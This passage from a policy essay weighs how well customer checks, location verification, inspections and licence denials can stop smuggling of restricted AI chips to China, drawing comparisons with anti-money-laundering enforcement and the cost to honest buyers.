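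### Evidence from anti-money-laundering rules

Banks have decades more experience with customer checks than chip sellers do, but the results are not encouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities probably seize or freeze about 0.2 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that authorities in the European Union provisionally seized 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1 percent. These percentages are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is.

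Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that anti-money-laundering checks cost businesses roughly $300 billion a year worldwide, about a hundred times the criminal money that authorities recovered.

Seizures are an incomplete measure of success, however. A bank that refuses to open an account for a drug trafficker seizes nothing, but the trafficker then has to pay a launderer or find a worse bank. Bank records also help police convict people long after the money has gone. A chip seller's checks may have the same hidden benefits, which is one reason to look at black-market prices as well as the number of servers seized.

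Chips should be easier to control than money. Few companies make them, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that Nvidia alone has 80 to 95 percent of the market. Large orders for AI servers are also few enough for people to examine each one, whereas American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. Every server also has a serial number. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) says a Bloomberg investigation found that a Chinese company had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Shanghai as security for a loan. Bloomberg used the rack's serial number and a public warranty database to trace it to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, but could not establish whether the United States had authorised the export. Gigabyte says it complies with the law.

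Large clusters are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

Finding smuggled chips in China does little good, because selling them is legal there and BIS can't seize them. Even if someone recovered a three-year-old chip, its owner would already have had three years of computing from it, whereas a bank can freeze a suspicious deposit years after it arrives and recover its full value. Checks on chips therefore have to work before the hardware reaches China, which is the stage where they have real advantages over checks for money laundering.

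### What would count as success

The checks have failed to keep every restricted chip out of China and will continue to fail. A university that wants eight chips can buy them from a small dealer, and no seller can investigate every such purchase. These small purchases matter if the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, because a laboratory can do useful weapons research with a few dozen. C4ADS reports that most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips covered in its report have ties to the government and the defence industry.

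BIS makes a weaker claim for the remote-access rule. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from restricted countries to train advanced models. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, so the checks can help by making chips scarcer, slower to obtain and more expensive, even if many still get through.

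Suppose a Chinese developer wants 100,000 chips and its smugglers can deliver 10,000 a month. It will have them all in ten months. If checks stop 60 percent of the deliveries, it will take 25 months, and by then its American rivals will probably have moved on to newer chips. The same checks would delay a weapons laboratory that needs 50 chips by only a few days.

### Enforcing the existing checks

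People who think customer checks would be enough can argue that nobody has properly tried them. Most of the known smuggling took place when BIS had hardly any inspectors in the region and data centres had no written duty to identify their customers' owners. The biggest schemes also seem to have had obvious weaknesses. According to Engadget, officials say Nvidia should have noticed that a Thai company buying Supermicro servers lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them.

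Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America" and not a red flag. It has a point about new orders, since cloud companies often buy servers before a building is ready. But a growth plan can't explain where delivered servers are, and a seller can ask to see them before shipping more.

Better checks on a few big buyers could prevent much of the smuggling if most of it resembles the known cases, in which two companies account for nearly all the alleged volume. But investigators are more likely to notice big schemes, so the known cases may not be typical. Epoch AI cites newspaper reports from 2024 that found 70 to 100 dealers in China, many of them selling dozens of chips at a time. If 100 dealers each sold 50 chips a month, they would sell 60,000 a year, and stopping the big buyers might do little to reduce those sales.

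Grunewald and Fist doubt that sellers' voluntary checks would dramatically reduce smuggling, because most of it happens after distributors have sold the chips. They add that companies have had a legal incentive to know as little as possible about who ends up with the chips, since criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. The November rule weakens that incentive by requiring suppliers to collect information. Nvidia has also become more cautious since the scandal. It has created a post of vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. It is much too early to measure the effect of the rule or of Nvidia's changes.

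### Adding location checks and inspectors

A second group thinks customer checks help only if someone also verifies where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on enforcing such rules through the chips themselves, argues that export controls rely on officials being able to confirm who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that in recent smuggling cases, investigators pieced together what had happened from shipping and payment records months or years later.

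Detecting diversion early matters because smugglers repeat what works. A company that diverts 1,000 chips a month and goes unnoticed for 18 months diverts 18,000. If a monthly location check shows that the first batch is gone and the supplier then stops shipping, only one or two thousand are lost. The check also does not rely on the customer's documents, because it measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip, which a forged lease does not change.

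Location checks would have done little about the chips already in China, and a smuggler can disconnect new ones. Inspectors then have to visit sites where chips stop responding, so location checks and inspections depend on each other. Grunewald and Fist also recommend rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that they say has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. A tip from a warehouse worker is another check that does not rely on the customer's documents. The case for combining these measures is good in theory, but nobody has yet tested the combination on smugglers at scale.

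### The cost to honest buyers, and Chinese alternatives

Delay probably costs large, honest buyers more than the checks do. Suppose a site visit and an ownership investigation cost $200,000. That is about 0.3 percent of the price of a $60 million order for 200 servers. But if the order waits three months for a licence, and the operator could have rented out the 1,600 chips for $2 an hour each, the operator loses about $6.9 million in revenue. For small buyers, the checks are the larger cost, because a $200,000 investigation would add two thirds to the price of a single server. Governments could reduce both costs by setting deadlines for licence decisions and letting several sellers rely on one recent investigation.

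The sudden changes of November 2026 were more disruptive than any questionnaire. Freedom Bunker, a weak source for this, reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that GPU rental prices fell as Asian data centres looked for American customers to fill their spare capacity. If that is right, operators lost money and companies renting computing power paid less.

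An honest operator in Malaysia might respond by buying Chinese chips. It would take a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may violate US export rules. It would also have trouble getting many at the moment because Chinese manufacturers can't meet demand at home, though that could change if they produce more. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025).

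Nvidia and AMD also argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports. Some evidence supports this. According to *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. The investor Stephen Wu says in the same report that Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which they can afford because electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the chips.

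Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, calls it "a delusion" to think that selling chips would keep China dependent on American ones, Free Malaysia Today reports. China's behaviour supports his view. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, according to Epoch AI. A government that restricts imports of legal American chips is unlikely to abandon its own chip industry because data centres in Johor check their customers less strictly.

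It is less clear how quickly that industry can replace Nvidia. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a December 2025 letter by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. He wrote that Huawei's apparent progress had relied on a chip it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip was expected to be worse. Grunewald and Fist found that only 2 of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei's announcements since the letter may prove Moolenaar wrong, but companies often announce chips before they can make them in quantity.

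The risk that customers will switch to alternatives is a stronger argument against refusing Chinese customers than against checking everyone else. A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent Nvidia chips has to look for something else, but a Brazilian hospital group will still want them after spending a week proving who owns it.

### Refusing or limiting supply

Some members of Congress think the United States should simply supply fewer advanced chips. In December 2025 six senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would make BIS reject, for at least 30 months, licence applications for chips more powerful than those it already allowed. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, one of the senators, Pete Ricketts, said that denying China the best chips is essential to national security because America leads in AI largely through its computing power.

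The licensing figures support this position. BIS can stop a licensed sale by denying the license, without having to catch anyone lying, and the sales it approved in six months exceeded the central estimate for two years of smuggling. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, tightening customer checks while approving hundreds of thousands of H200s makes little sense. Supporters of selling China limited numbers of older chips can reply that the government at least knows who receives the licensed ones.

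But a ban on sales to China does not remove the need for checks elsewhere, because the smuggled chips in these estimates were already banned from sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of smuggled chips roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, and thinks this was partly because tighter controls made smuggling more profitable. More powerful chips also became available, so the ban may explain only some of the increase.

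To do without checks, the United States would have to refuse chips to every country from which someone might smuggle them. The restrictions of November 2026 partly did this, and The Straits Times reports that they have largely cut off Chinese laboratories from newer and more powerful chips. That is impressive after two weeks, if it lasts, but it is little evidence of how well customer checks work, because the licence requirement for five more countries and the limit on renting took effect on 19 November, and Nvidia reportedly ordered its halt to shipments on 26 November. The restrictions also hurt honest buyers in Southeast Asia.

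Limiting how many chips each unproven buyer can receive would cost less. If a new company can receive only 1,000 chips until an outside inspector confirms that they are in place and running, a smuggler whose forged documents pass every paper check gets 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. A smuggler with ten shell companies could still collect 10,000, so sellers would have to share enough information to recognise that the companies are connected.
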